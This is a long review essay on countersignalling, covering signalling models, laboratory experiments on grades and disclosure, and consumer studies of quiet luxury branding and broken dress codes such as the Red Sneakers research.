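Orzach and Tauman (2005), in *Strategic dropouts*, treat leaving school as a signal. In their model, education improves an ordinary person's chances of building a successful enterprise, but gifted people are more likely to succeed than ordinary people with any level of education. In a separating equilibrium, gifted people get less education than ordinary people, and investors back the gifted people.

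This works only if successful enterprises are valuable enough, but not too valuable. Suppose that a gifted person succeeds half the time and an educated ordinary person one time in five. Investors will back the gifted but not the educated ordinary person if a success is worth between two and five times the investment. At higher values they would be willing to back both, and the separation that Orzach and Tauman describe would no longer hold. Dropping out should therefore depend on the returns to new businesses, even if investors' evidence about individuals stays the same. With only two types, education falls with ability but never rises, so a less able group must be added to the model for education to rise and then fall.

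### When the signal itself is noisy

*Stochastic Signaling* (Truyts, 2012) shows that better outside information does not always reduce signalling if the signal is noisy too. Veblen's account of showy clothes seems to imply that it does. He observed that city people spent more on such clothes than farmers with the same income, and thought this was because city people were always meeting strangers, who had no other way of judging them.

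In Truyts's model, the sender is either a high or a low type. The receiver sees the signal distorted by random noise, along with a piece of outside evidence that may be wrong. Because noise can produce any reading, Bayes' rule always determines what the receiver should believe. Under Truyts's conditions, the model has only one equilibrium.

More accurate outside evidence makes both types signal more if the receiver initially thinks the sender is unlikely to be a high type, and less if the receiver thinks the sender is likely to be one. The table shows why with a simplified calculation, which assumes that a high type is four times as likely as a low type to produce a good reading of the signal, and that outside evidence, when available, is right 80% of the time. For a sender who is a high type, it gives the amount by which a good reading raises the receiver's estimate of the chance that the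 sender is one.

| Receiver's initial estimate | Average gain without outside evidence | Average gain with outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 percentage points | 23 percentage points |
| 80% | 14 percentage points | 9 percentage points |

When the receiver is sceptical, neither the signal nor outside evidence is convincing alone, but together they can be. The signal then becomes more valuable to a high type, and low types respond by signalling more too, to be harder to distinguish. When the receiver is already favourable, good outside evidence is often convincing enough that the signal adds little.

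Truyts also finds that better outside evidence can leave the receiver less well informed. This can happen if high types cut back their signalling much more than low types do, because the signal then distinguishes the two types less clearly. The information lost this way can outweigh the gain from the better evidence.

High types always signal more than low types in this model, so the best firms may still advertise the most even if a new rating system leads to less advertising. An increase in advertising would also not prove that the ratings had failed to inform customers.

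In Daley and Green's model, only the grade is noisy. Kellogg Insight gives eBay seller ratings, bond ratings and product reviews as examples of grades. Senders weigh the cost of the signal against the risk of relying on the grade, and those with a good reputation have less need to signal.

Comparing sellers with different reputations can therefore suggest countersignalling where there is none. Well-known sellers might signal less than unknown ones because buyers already think well of them, even if, among sellers with the same reputation, the better ones signal at least as much as the worse ones. A test for countersignalling has to compare sellers whom buyers initially regard as equals.

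### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Key assumption | Who pools with whom | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information | Receivers have noisy evidence that the sender cannot see | High with low | Silent high types fare better than silent low types |
| Double crossing without side information | Gains from reputation run out sooner for high types | High with intermediate; the lowest may separate | Receivers treat both members of a pair alike |
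| Overeagerness | High types have better alternatives, and very low signals bring rejection | Nobody exactly, but noisy results overlap | Above the minimum, better results earn less |
| Signal burying | Hidden signals sometimes come to light | High with low, until discovery | The best have paid for the signal, and its discovery impresses receivers |
| Universal burying | High types' hidden signals are easier to discover | High with medium | Almost nobody boasts openly |
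| Unsure senders | Revealing actions help senders to choose a career | High with low | Middling senders change course after bad results |
| Education as self-discovery | The most and least able already know which job suits them | Nobody; they take different jobs | The pattern survives when firms know as much as workers |
| Strategic dropouts | Investors want to back gifted people only | Nobody; the two types separate | Dropping out depends on the value of new enterprises |
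| Noisy signal with outside evidence | Both sources can mislead | Nobody; high types signal more | Better evidence increases signalling when receivers are sceptical |

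## Experiments with paid decisions

In an experiment, researchers can assign senders' quality and decide what side information receivers get about it. They can then change only that information and see whether the best senders stop signalling. Feltovich and colleagues ran such an experiment in the autumn of 1995 and published it with their theory.

### A test score under a seal

Each of the eight sessions had 16 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, who played high-school students. At the start of a round, everyone drew a folded slip of paper that showed their skill level. They chose a "good grade" or a "bad grade", then broke a seal on the slip to find out whether they had passed a test. Their salary was the average productivity of everyone in that round with the same grade and test result.

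| Type | Number in each round | Productivity | Cost of a good grade | Pass rate, informative test | Pass rate, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 900 | −25 (a bonus) | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 8 | 700 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Low | 4 | 400 | 350 | 0% | 50% |

The grade was the signal and the test result was the side information. The test was informative in four sessions and random in the other four, so in those only the grade could indicate skill. Theory predicts that high and medium types will both get good grades if the test is random, but that only medium types will if it is informative. Each version of the game has only one equilibrium, so theory predicts a single outcome for each.

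Two features of the design worked against countersignalling. High types received a bonus of 25 points for a good grade, so they would always have chosen one if employers could see their skill. The labels "good" and "bad" also made signalling sound like the right thing to do.

Each session had a practice round and then 12 more, except for one session with the random test, which ran out of time after 10. After every round, the experimenters posted how many students of each type had chosen each grade, how they had done on the test, and what each combination had earned. At the end they drew one round at random and paid each student a cent for every point earned in it, plus $5. The average student took home about $11.

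### What the students did

At first the informative test made almost no difference. The table gives the number of good grades chosen out of the number of choices made.

| Rounds | Test | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Informative | 47 of 48 (98%) | 77 of 96 (80%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| 1–3 | Random | 47 of 48 (98%) | 74 of 96 (77%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| 10–12 | Informative | 27 of 48 (56%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
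| 10–12 | Random | 38 of 40 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| 12 only | Informative | 7 of 16 (44%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| 12 only | Random | 11 of 12 (92%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

By the last round, most high types in the informative sessions turned down both the bonus and the good grade, while all but one in the random sessions still took them. Students in the same session react to the same posted results, so Feltovich and colleagues compared whole sessions rather than treating each choice as independent. For high types, the difference between conditions is significant at the 5% level in rounds 10 to 12, but only at the 10% level in round 12 alone, according to their 1998 working paper.

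In the late rounds, medium and low types also signalled significantly less when the test was informative, which the theory does not predict. Their incentives may explain this. In equilibrium, a medium type who gets a good grade gains 242 points if the test is random but only 15 if it is informative. A low type who gets a good grade loses 35 points if the test is random and 110 if it is informative.

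The experiment shows fairly clearly that side information makes high types signal less. Countersignalling also requires them to signal less than medium types in the same market, which the results only suggest. In the final round with the informative test, 44% of high types and 72% of medium types chose good grades. A chi-square test on the individual choices gives a *p*-value of about 0.12, and a rank test on individuals over the last three rounds gives 0.064. A comparison of session averages finds no significant difference.

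The trend over time is more encouraging for the theory. In the informative sessions, the share of high types with good grades fell by 42 percentage points between the first three rounds and the last three, compared with 5 points for medium types and 8 for low types.

High types' choices also varied widely between the four informative sessions. Over all 12 rounds, they chose good grades 58%, 69%, 79% and 96% of the time. In the 96% session, they countersignalled in only 2 of 48 choices. No other type, in either condition, varied by as much as 20 percentage points between sessions.

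### Why high types were slow to stop

High types who signalled in the early rounds may not have been making a mistake. A bad grade sets high types apart from medium types only if medium types get good grades, and at first about a quarter of them didn't. Medium types who got a bad grade and passed the test received the same salary as high types who did the same.

Feltovich and colleagues calculate that if three of the four high types choose good grades, the fourth should choose a bad one only if at least seven of the eight medium types choose good ones. That happened in only 18 of the 48 rounds. With six medium types choosing good grades, the fourth high type could expect about 840 points from a good grade, including the bonus, and 814 from a bad one, based on the salary table.

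A bad grade becomes worthwhile for a high type more easily once other high types have chosen one. By the same calculation, six signalling medium types are enough if one other high type already chooses a bad grade, and three are enough if all three others do. A session in which one or two high types experimented early could therefore move towards countersignalling while another session stayed where it began. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that this feedback explains the differences between sessions.

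A medium type would gain 145 points by choosing a good grade if everyone else with high or medium skill did the same. That gain shrank towards 15 points as high types switched to bad grades, which may be why a quarter of the medium types were still choosing bad grades at the end. Those choices in turn made countersignalling less attractive to high types.

The sums were small. A high type gained about 14 points by choosing a bad grade when six medium types signalled and one other high type held back. Those points were worth 14 cents, and the round had only a one-in-twelve chance of counting. More rounds or higher pay might have brought the students closer to the predicted outcome, but the data don't show whether they would have reached it.

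### An employer who always knows the average

A computer played the employer and paid every group exactly what its members were worth on average in that round. If all four high types switched to bad grades together, their salary rose immediately.

Using a computer in place of employers saved money and meant the students didn't have to guess how an employer would interpret a bad grade. It also left half of the theory untested. Feltovich and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether senders countersignal, but not whether receivers recognise it. The computer was given the answers, whereas a person hiring these students would have had to work out that a bad grade with a passed test was the best combination, better than a good grade with a passed test.

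The posted results also helped. Few job applicants see a table of what silent and boastful candidates of each ability earned last month. The experiment shows that many people will give up a bonus and a flattering label if they can see that they earn more by doing so. Whether they would earn more depends on how human receivers respond.

The informative test was also unusually accurate, since its results always distinguished high types from low types. This design did not test the harder case, in which a high type who does not signal may be mistaken for a low type.

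### Noise in the signal itself

Other experiments have added noise to the signal instead of giving the receiver separate evidence. In one by de Haan and colleagues, participants tended to move from a separating outcome to a pooling one as the noise grew, although both outcomes were equilibria at intermediate and high noise levels.

The result hardest to reconcile with theory came at low levels of noise. In theory, a little noise destroys the separating equilibrium if high types are rare enough, but the participants separated anyway and kept doing so. De Haan and colleagues can explain this with a simple model of learning, in which people repeat what has worked, copy others and adjust their expectations. Stable behaviour in a laboratory therefore does not prove that the players have found an equilibrium, and an equilibrium may still be relevant even if they fail to reach it within 12 rounds.

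Jeitschko and Normann found behaviour closer to the theory. With noisy signals, their participants signalled more and made choices that matched the equilibrium better than with exact signals. In their model, noise leaves only one equilibrium, whereas exact signals allow both pooling and separation, so participants with noisy signals had less need to coordinate on which equilibrium to play.

Neither experiment could have produced countersignalling, because both use only two types, as *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) points out in reviewing this work. The experiments do show that people respond sensibly to uncertainty about how others will read them, as medium types must in the theory of countersignalling.

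### Two reasons to hide from classmates

Students who avoid visible effort look like countersignallers. Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen (2018), in *Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool?*, tested two other reasons for avoiding it in three Los Angeles high schools. They offered students free preparation for the SAT, a college admissions test. The package normally costs a little over $100 and includes an app, a diagnostic test and individual tutoring. Some students believed that their classmates might learn whether they had signed up and how they had scored on the diagnostic test, while others believed that both would stay private.

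Fewer students signed up if they expected their classmates to find out, and the drop was almost identical in the two kinds of school studied. In the one school with low average achievement and a high share of minority students, the researchers expected effort itself to be unpopular, because it would suggest that a student cared too little about her friends. In the other two schools, which had higher achievement and smaller minority shares, they expected students to worry about looking stupid.

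To tell these motives apart, Bursztyn and colleagues made the package a lottery prize and varied the chance of winning. Classmates could learn that a student had signed up even if she lost, but they could see her diagnostic score only if she won.

As an invented example, suppose the package is worth 40 to a student, and she loses 10 in popularity if others see her sign up. She signs up if her chance of winning is 75%, because she expects to gain 30 from the package, but not if it is 10%, because she then expects only 4. Now suppose instead that signing up makes her look clever, which is worth 5 to her, but that her low score will be published if she wins, a loss of 60. With a 10% chance of winning she comes out 3 ahead on average, because her score will probably stay hidden, but with a 75% chance she comes out 10 behind. A better chance of winning therefore makes a student more likely to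 sign up if she is hiding effort and less likely if she is hiding low ability.

As the researchers had predicted before the experiment, a better chance of winning raised sign-ups in the first school and lowered them in the two higher-achieving schools when sign-ups were public. The fall came mainly from students with lower grades, who had the most to fear from a published score. When sign-ups were private, the chance of winning made no difference in either type of school.

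Neither motive is countersignalling. Students in the first school gave up a signal of ability to signal loyalty or sociability instead. In the other schools the weaker students withdrew, whereas a countersignaller is a strong student who expects her classmates to know how good she is. The experiment does not rule out that a few of the best students also stayed away for that reason, but it shows how easily an observer could mistake embarrassment for confidence.

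In an earlier study by Bursztyn and Jensen, students who took both honours and ordinary classes were more likely to sign up if their honours classmates would see the decision. So the same person may hide effort from one group and show it to another, even if both have the same evidence about her ability.

### Receivers who trust silence

Experiments on truthful disclosure have directly studied how human receivers interpret silence. In the game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), the sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and decides whether to reveal it, but she cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer his guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher he guesses.

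Under complete unravelling, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1. Senders with the highest numbers did reveal them almost every time, but some with middling numbers kept quiet. Silence benefited them because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. If silence leads to an average guess of 2.5, for example, a sender with a 2 does better to say nothing. When asked what they expected receivers to guess, senders were accurate on average.

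Receivers might guess too high because the game confuses them or because they want to be generous to the sender. Jin and colleagues measured both tendencies from the guesses people made after a sender had revealed the number, when a selfish receiver who understood the game would simply repeat it. These tendencies were too weak to explain the mistakes receivers made when the sender stayed silent. Most receivers seemed either to allow almost fully for the sender's reasons for staying silent or to ignore them almost completely.

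The same people could be shrewd as senders and trusting as receivers, even after playing both roles. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's job is harder because he has to reason about what a sender with each possible number would have done.

When receivers learned the true number after every round, their guesses improved and senders came to reveal all but the worst numbers. With no feedback, or with feedback only about the group as a whole, people learned much more slowly. If they also kept the same role throughout, there was no significant improvement.

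Competition may also improve receivers' judgement. Jin and colleagues report that in a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, unravelling did occur when receivers bid against each other for the seller's goods. But auctions introduce other biases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

These results offer another explanation for some of the silence that might look like countersignalling. If receivers are too trusting, a sender of middling quality may benefit from staying silent. The two explanations differ on the best senders, who stay silent under countersignalling but were the keenest to disclose in this experiment. They also differ on how receivers judge silent senders. In a countersignalling equilibrium, receivers judge them correctly on average, while trusting receivers overrate them.

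In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more of their bad news when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed one attribute and withheld the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

### When the public news is already good

None of these receivers had any other evidence about the sender. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) added a public signal correlated with what the sender privately knew. Senders disclosed less when the public signal was more favourable, and receivers who heard nothing from the sender moved their guesses towards the public signal.

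In a simplified example, the sender's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and disclosure reveals it exactly. Half of receivers are trusting and ignore the reasons for silence, while the other half take them into account. With no public signal, trusting receivers guess that a silent sender's quality is 50. The average guess across all receivers settles at about 33, so senders whose quality is lower than that stay silent.

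Now suppose a sender has a published score of 80, and everyone knows that such scores are exactly right half the time and meaningless otherwise. Trusting receivers raise their guess about a silent sender to 65. The others ignore the score, reasoning that a sender who was really worth 80 would have said so. The average guess after silence is now about 43, so every sender worth less than 43 stays silent. Receivers therefore learn less about the senders whose scores are meaningless than they would without scores.

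Chen and Jin find that a public signal can leave receivers less informed overall because it crowds out disclosure. The loss is greatest when the correlation is intermediate, because a nearly useless signal hardly changes anyone's guess, and receivers can learn what they need from a nearly perfect one even if the sender discloses nothing.

This is evidence for one part of countersignalling, that outside information can make people disclose less, but not for the full pattern. In the model, senders disclose if their news is good enough to beat what silence would earn. A favourable public signal raises that threshold, but senders at the very top still exceed it and disclose. The mechanism also depends on receivers being naive, whereas receivers in a countersignalling equilibrium understand exactly why a sender keeps quiet. Finally, in countersignalling, uncertainty about what receivers know separates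 medium types from high ones. Senders in this model don't face that uncertainty because the signal is public.

### How many trusting receivers it takes

Receivers have to make harder inferences in countersignalling than in unravelling. They have to treat silence as a good sign if the other evidence is good and as a bad sign if it isn't, and conclude that someone who offers proof of competence is probably ordinary. If many receivers don't recognise silence as bad news even in a game with five numbers, there is reason to doubt that they will make these inferences.

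In the job interview, whether a high type should mention her grades depends on how many interviewers expect countersignalling. Suppose half the applicants are medium types and a quarter of references for high and low types are wrong. A trusting interviewer accepts good grades as proof that an applicant isn't a low type and reads the reference correctly, but infers nothing from whether she mentions her grades. A high type can expect about 774 from him if she mentions them and 706 if she doesn't. An interviewer who expects countersignalling would pay her 700 on average if she mentions them and 712.5 if she doesn't. Staying silent gains her so little with the second kind that she should mention her grades if more than about 16% of interviewers are trusting.

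When references are more accurate, countersignalling can continue even if many more interviewers are trusting. If only one reference in ten is wrong, high types keep quiet unless more than about 77% of interviewers are trusting. If references are perfect, a good one already rules out a low type, so a trusting interviewer pays a high type the same whether or not she mentions her grades. She then does better to keep quiet as long as any interviewer understands why.

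The Pittsburgh experiment could be repeated with people as employers, who would see each student's grade and test result and set a salary before learning anyone's skill. In the predicted equilibrium, a student who passed the informative test is worth 900 with a bad grade and 700 with a good one. An employer who looked only at the test would offer 800 to both. The experiment would show whether employers learn to offer more to the student with the bad grade.

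## Consumption: how observers judge quiet brands and broken dress codes

Marketing researchers have asked people a similar question about handbags and dress codes instead of grades. A person's wealth or standing is her type, a visible logo or a formal outfit is the signal, and anyone who sees her is a receiver. If people countersignal, those in the middle should wear the logo, and the richest and poorest should not. Observers should also think less of a rich person who wears it.

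### Logos and prices

In *Subtle Signals of Inconspicuous Consumption*, Berger and Ward (2010) first picked 120 pairs of sunglasses at random from large retail websites, and coders recorded whether each pair had a visible brand name or logo. The share that did was 21% for pairs under $50, rose to 84% between $100 and $300, and fell to 30% above $500.

They also scored the branding on 110 shoulder bags from three American department stores, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (a large name and a large logo).

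| Price of bag | Average branding score |
|---|---|
| Under $100 | 0.25 |
| $100–$200 | 0.75 |
| $200–$300 | 1.42 |
| $400–$500 | 0.57 |
| $500–$600 | 0.40 |
| Over $600 | 0.20 |

Visible branding first rises with price and then falls, as countersignalling predicts. Thrift can't explain the fall, because the buyer of a plain $600 bag pays more than the buyer of a $250 bag with a logo. But this evidence covers only products, since manufacturers decided where to put the logos and nobody recorded who bought the bags or how rich they were.

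### Mistaking expensive bags for cheap ones

Berger and Ward showed 40 undergraduates photographs of 30 bags and asked them to guess the prices. The participants who weren't fashion students could tell expensive bags from cheap ones only if the branding was large. When it was small, they guessed an average of $166 for the expensive bags and $165 for the cheap ones. They did no better with bags that had no obvious logo. In another study by Berger and Ward, only 12% of participants could name the brand of a subtly marked bag.

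Countersignalling depends on this confusion with low types to keep people of middling wealth from copying the rich. But the students saw the bags without their owners, so they had no side information. Their guesses show that an expensive plain bag can pass for a cheap one, but not that observers would make this mistake less often about a rich woman than about a woman of middling wealth.

### A subtle signal is not the same as no signal

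The fashion students in the same study could tell expensive bags from cheap ones whether or not there was a logo, so the plain bags must have carried information that the other students missed. In the study of brand recognition, most people who correctly named a subtly marked brand said they had recognized it by the product's shape, design or style.

Berger and Ward next asked 48 women, again a mix of fashion students and others, to choose between bags of the same brand and price, one with a visible logo or pattern and one without. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers showing a stronger preference for the plainer bag, fashion students averaged 5.0 and the others 3.9, which works out to a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Fashion students also cared more about standing apart from mainstream consumers, which statistically accounted for about half of the gap.

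Two further studies produced results that a simple dislike of logos would not explain. Among 56 women, fashion students again had a stronger preference for plainer handbags than the other women did (5.3 against 4.5), but the two groups did not differ in their preferences for socks and underwear, which reveal less about the wearer. Among 112 women recruited online, those who knew a lot about fashion had a stronger preference for the plainer bag if their peers would see it (5.1) than if they were running errands alone (3.9). In public they also favoured little-known labels, even though those labels' bags had the more prominent logos.

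These women were still sending a signal, but only some people could read it. This is closer to signal burying than to countersignalling. A countersignaller does what low types do, whereas a woman with an expensive plain bag has bought something that low types cannot afford and that an expert can recognise.

Using the numbers from the job interview, suppose everyone values a woman with a logo bag at 700. People who recognise an expensive plain bag value its owner at 900, and everyone else values her at 400. If a share *p* of the people she meets recognise it, her average valuation with the plain bag is 400 + 500*p*, so she should choose it if *p* is above 60%. A fashion editor might meet enough people who recognise the bag, while an equally rich dentist might not. They would then choose different bags even though they are of the same type.

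The formula is the same as the one for a medium type's payoff from silence, except that the chance of meeting an expert replaces the chance of a good reference. But the interviewer received the reference whatever the applicant said about her grades, whereas the expert gets the favourable evidence from the bag itself and would not have it if the owner carried a cheap one instead. Berger and Ward draw a similar contrast. In their example of countersignalling, a rich person drives a modest car, and observers can tell she is rich from her expensive clothes. An observer who knows how to read a subtle mark needs no such additional evidence.

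In the online sample, knowledge of fashion predicted a preference for subtle bags, but income did not. If these women were signalling a quality, it was probably knowledge or taste rather than wealth. Subtle signals can also be unrelated to the sender's quality. Berger and Ward cite an account of gay men before the 1980s who wore jeans, lumber shirts and heavy boots to find friends without attracting hostility. Other gay men recognised the look at once, but most colleagues did not.

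### Rich people who want different audiences

*Signaling Status with Luxury Goods* (Han, Nunes and Drèze, 2010) explains loud and quiet branding by dividing consumers according to wealth and craving for status. Rich people who crave status buy conspicuous brands to set themselves apart from the less affluent, who recognise only loud signals. People who crave status but cannot afford luxury buy conspicuous counterfeits. Rich people who don't crave status prefer quiet goods.

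A summary of the paper on the blog Retailomania (2010) calls this last group "patricians" and reports that only they read subtle cues correctly in a field study. They also pay more, because luxury brands charge more for quieter items, according to USC's press release about the research, *When the Quiet Logo Speaks Volumes* (2010).

Quiet and loud buyers can therefore be equally rich but differ in whose opinion they care about. In the model of Feltovich and colleagues, by contrast, every sender wants the same receiver to think as highly of her as possible. Finding that the quiet rich and the loud rich were equally wealthy would be evidence for Han and colleagues' explanation and against countersignalling about wealth.

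The pattern of counterfeiting fits both accounts. Han and colleagues say that counterfeiters mostly copy the loud designs, and under countersignalling, the medium types' signal is also the one low types would want to fake. Cheap fakes would threaten a countersignalling equilibrium, because low types would buy them and the logo would no longer show that its owner was at least a medium type.

Branding also changes with the economy. *Conspicuous Consumption in a Recession* reports that Gucci and Louis Vuitton, which sell to both loud and quiet buyers, made their branding more prominent during a recession. Brands that serve mainly one kind of buyer, such as Hermès at the quiet end and Prada at the loud end, did not. A possible reason is that the customers most likely to keep buying were those who craved status, though the paper describes its evidence as far from conclusive. If that is right,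 the amount of branding at a given price depends partly on who is still shopping, and the curve for handbags does not show a fixed relation between wealth and display.

### Gym clothes in a boutique

Dressing badly is closer to countersignalling than carrying a plain designer bag is, because poor people can also dress badly. In *The Red Sneakers Effect*, Bellezza, Gino and Keinan (2013) studied how observers judge people who break a dress code.

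At a 2011 conference on consumer research, researchers scored the clothes of 76 people from 0 to 4, giving one point each for a blazer, a button-down shirt or dress, formal trousers and dress shoes. Scholars who had published more articles tended to dress less formally. The correlation was −0.35 for all peer-reviewed articles and −0.53 for articles in leading journals, and the pattern held after the researchers allowed for gender and years since the doctorate.

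Thrift could explain this, since colleagues already know who the productive scholars are. The researchers also fitted only a straight line, so they could not tell whether the least productive scholars dressed casually too, as countersignalling predicts.

The experiments can better separate the two explanations, because if the best people dress down only because a suit is redundant, wearing one should not hurt them. Bellezza and colleagues asked 109 women in Milan to judge an imaginary customer entering a luxury boutique. In one version, she wore either gym clothes and a jacket or a dress and a fur coat; in another, either flip-flops and a Swatch or heeled sandals and a Rolex. The participants rated how likely she was to buy something, how much she would spend and whether she could afford the most expensive items.

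Fifty-two of the women worked in such boutiques. They thought the badly dressed customer was the better prospect and more likely to be a celebrity. The other 57, recruited at the central railway station, thought the elegant customer was a much better prospect.

In a second experiment, 159 people at Harvard, most of them students, read about a 45-year-old professor called Mike. He was either clean-shaven and wore a tie or had a beard and wore a T-shirt. When the description placed him at a "top-tier" university, participants thought better of him as a teacher and researcher if he wore the T-shirt. When it said only that he taught at a university, they slightly preferred the tie, though the difference was not quite significant.

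The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, including those from two later experiments. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

| Norm broken | Observers or condition | Rating if norm followed | Rating if norm broken | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym clothes in boutique | Shop assistants | 3.8 | 4.9 | +0.8 |
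| Gym clothes in boutique | Women at station | 5.7 | 3.5 | −1.6 |
| Flip-flops and Swatch | Shop assistants | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| Flip-flops and Swatch | Women at station | 5.6 | 3.4 | −1.6 |
| Professor in T-shirt | Top-tier university | 5.0 | 5.7 | +0.7 |
| Professor in T-shirt | University not described | 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| Red bow tie at black-tie party | Intention not mentioned | 4.2 | 4.9 | +0.6 |
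| Red bow tie at black-tie party | No intention to deviate | 4.2 | 4.0 | Not significant |
| Own slide design in contest | Online participants | 4.2 | 5.0 | +0.9 |

Countersignalling predicts that a tie would lower a professor's standing and that a fur coat would make a shopper look poorer, whereas thrift does not. Among the consumer studies, these ratings are the best evidence that receivers can think less of someone for sending a signal. They partly resolve the doubt left by the Pittsburgh experiment, where a computer played the employer.

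The classroom result also raises a problem, because if students assume that every professor at a top-tier university is at least competent, a mediocre one can wear a T-shirt there without much risk. Casual dress would then spread to the whole faculty, and students could no longer learn anything from it. A mediocre professor would keep wearing a tie only if students had other evidence that could expose him, such as his lectures.

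### Autonomy and the cost of disapproval

Bellezza and colleagues explain their results by *autonomy*, a person's ability to act as she likes and bear the consequences. They tested this with the last two cases in the table. In the first, 141 online participants read about Charles, who wears a red or a black bow tie to his golf club's black-tie party, and guessed whether he was one of the club's top members and whether he had won golf competitions. In the second, 149 participants judged a student in a business-plan contest who used either his own slide design or the official one that most contestants chose.

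Participants thought that both men had more autonomy if they broke the norm, and this statistically accounted for the higher ratings. However, one of the two questions about autonomy asked whether the man could "afford to do" what he wanted, which is close to asking about his status. The same people also answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so the ratings cannot show that a belief about autonomy came first and caused the belief about status.

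If autonomy is the right explanation, it also suggests ordinary signalling rather than countersignalling. Bellezza and colleagues argue that people who break a norm risk disapproval, and that high-status people can bear it more easily. Schooling plays the same role in Spence's model, where more able workers find it easier.

The red bow tie fits this description well, because it is a conspicuous extra and nothing suggests that the club's lowest-status members wear one. Gym clothes in a boutique are a better illustration of countersignalling, because a woman who can afford nothing else may also wear them, so rich and poor look alike. The paper, however, treats all these cases as the same effect.

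### Familiarity and intention

People who hope to gain by breaking a norm may need observers who know the setting and believe the breach was deliberate. In the boutique studies, the shop assistants and the women at the station read the same descriptions and had similar incomes, but the assistants had worked in fashion for an average of 12 years. One assistant said that "wealthy people sometimes dress very badly to demonstrate superiority", a possibility that did not occur to the women at the station. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the researchers could not assign people to jobs, but the gap in their responses fits the idea that countersignals work only on receivers who have learned who sends them.

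A less obvious requirement is that the behavior seem intentional. The interviewer did not need to know why an applicant kept quiet, because he had a reference. An observer without a reference can instead consider whether the behavior was intentional. A poor woman wears gym clothes to the boutique because she has no choice, so evidence that a shopper chose them from a full wardrobe rules out the lowest type.

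The bow tie experiment supports this idea. When the description added that Charles had not meant to break the dress code, the red tie no longer improved his ratings. His perceived autonomy fell from 6.0 to 5.2 on the seven-point scale, but was still higher than with a black tie.

Real observers aren't told what someone intended. Some breaches, such as a red bow tie, look deliberate, but others look the same whether or not the person had a choice. Bellezza and colleagues mention the film *Pretty Woman*, in which assistants on Rodeo Drive snub a badly dressed customer because nothing suggests that she meant to dress that way. They propose that a high price could show that the choice was deliberate, as with $300 jeans for people who want to look poor. But an observer who recognises the jeans is again relying on an expensive signal.

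Observers' own tastes matter too. In the experiment with the slides, participants with a strong desire to be different from others rated the unconventional student about 1.3 points higher than the conventional one, a figure calculated from the published regression. The gap was not significant among participants with a weak desire to be different. The breaches in these experiments were all mild, and Bellezza and colleagues suggest that observers might not accept more serious ones.

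### What a middling customer would risk

A shopper can't choose who sees her. In the gym-clothes study, dressing down raised her rating by 1.1 points among shop assistants and lowered it by 2.2 among women at the station. If she values both groups' ratings equally, dressing down helps her overall only if more than two-thirds of the people who see her know the setting as well as the assistants do. For the flip-flops and Swatch, the threshold is about 79%.

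Those break-even points are the same for a rich woman and a middling one, because the descriptions gave observers no other information. A customer of modest means who knew the assistants' habits could wear gym clothes and get the same flattering guess. If many did, the guess would soon be wrong. For countersignalling to last, the customer of modest means must do worse than a rich woman in the same clothes, perhaps because her manner or her questions about prices reveal that she isn't rich.

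None of the experiments tested this. The customers and the professor were fictional, so there was no real wealth or ability to check the ratings against. The assistants' beliefs may be accurate, and a store manager in Rome told the researchers that some of his very best customers dress casually, but there were no sales records to confirm this. The studies also measured beliefs about one sender at a time and gave nobody a chance to respond to those beliefs, so they cannot show what would happen in equilibrium.

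### How reliable the results are

The paper's title comes from one of its weakest studies. A professor taught a 90-minute class to business executives in red Converse sneakers. Of the 59 men included in the analysis, those who had owned shoes in a distinctive colour rated her status at 5.6, compared with 5.1 for the rest. She taught no comparison class in ordinary shoes, so the study can't show whether the sneakers helped.

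Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists, presented evidence of fraud in four other papers co-written by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors. It reported that Harvard had asked for three to be retracted and that the fourth already had been. Gino has denied wrongdoing. The bloggers said that, as far as they knew, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data in question.

Those findings are not evidence against the red sneakers paper, which draws on Bellezza's doctoral dissertation. The Many Co-Authors project asks Gino's collaborators where the data for each joint article came from, but it publishes their answers without vetting them. An independent replication would do more to settle the matter, but none seems to be available.

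Research of this kind needs replication, because a very large effect in a first study can vanish in a second. In *Super-Size Me*, for example, Tunca, Ziano and Wenting repeated an experiment on a separate claim, that people see larger products as a sign of higher status. Other researchers had originally found an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations. The repeat, with 415 participants, found no significant effect, and the difference ran in the opposite direction.

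### Potato chips with foie gras

A rich person can reduce the risk of looking poor by combining something cheap with something expensive. Bellezza and Berger argue in *Trickle-Round Signals* (2020) that elites borrow from the lower classes in this way to distinguish themselves from the middle class. Adding foie gras to potato chips, for example, keeps a restaurant from being mistaken for a cheap diner. On the menus of 1,309 New York restaurants, lowbrow dishes came with ingredients such as truffle or lobster 8.4% of the time at expensive restaurants and 4.0% of the time elsewhere.

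Bellezza and Berger then asked 410 participants to choose between upscale and downscale bags, hats and shoes. In another study, 259 women chose between an upscale item, a downscale item and a luxury item that looked downscale, such as a designer "trash bag". The researchers measured status by knowledge of fashion.

| Choice | Low knowledge | Middling knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
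| Downscale item, first study | 31.1% | 36.8% | 46.6% |
| Downscale item, second study | 17.6% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Upscale item, second study | 77.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Luxury item with downscale look, second study | 5.1% | 9.9% | 14.4% |

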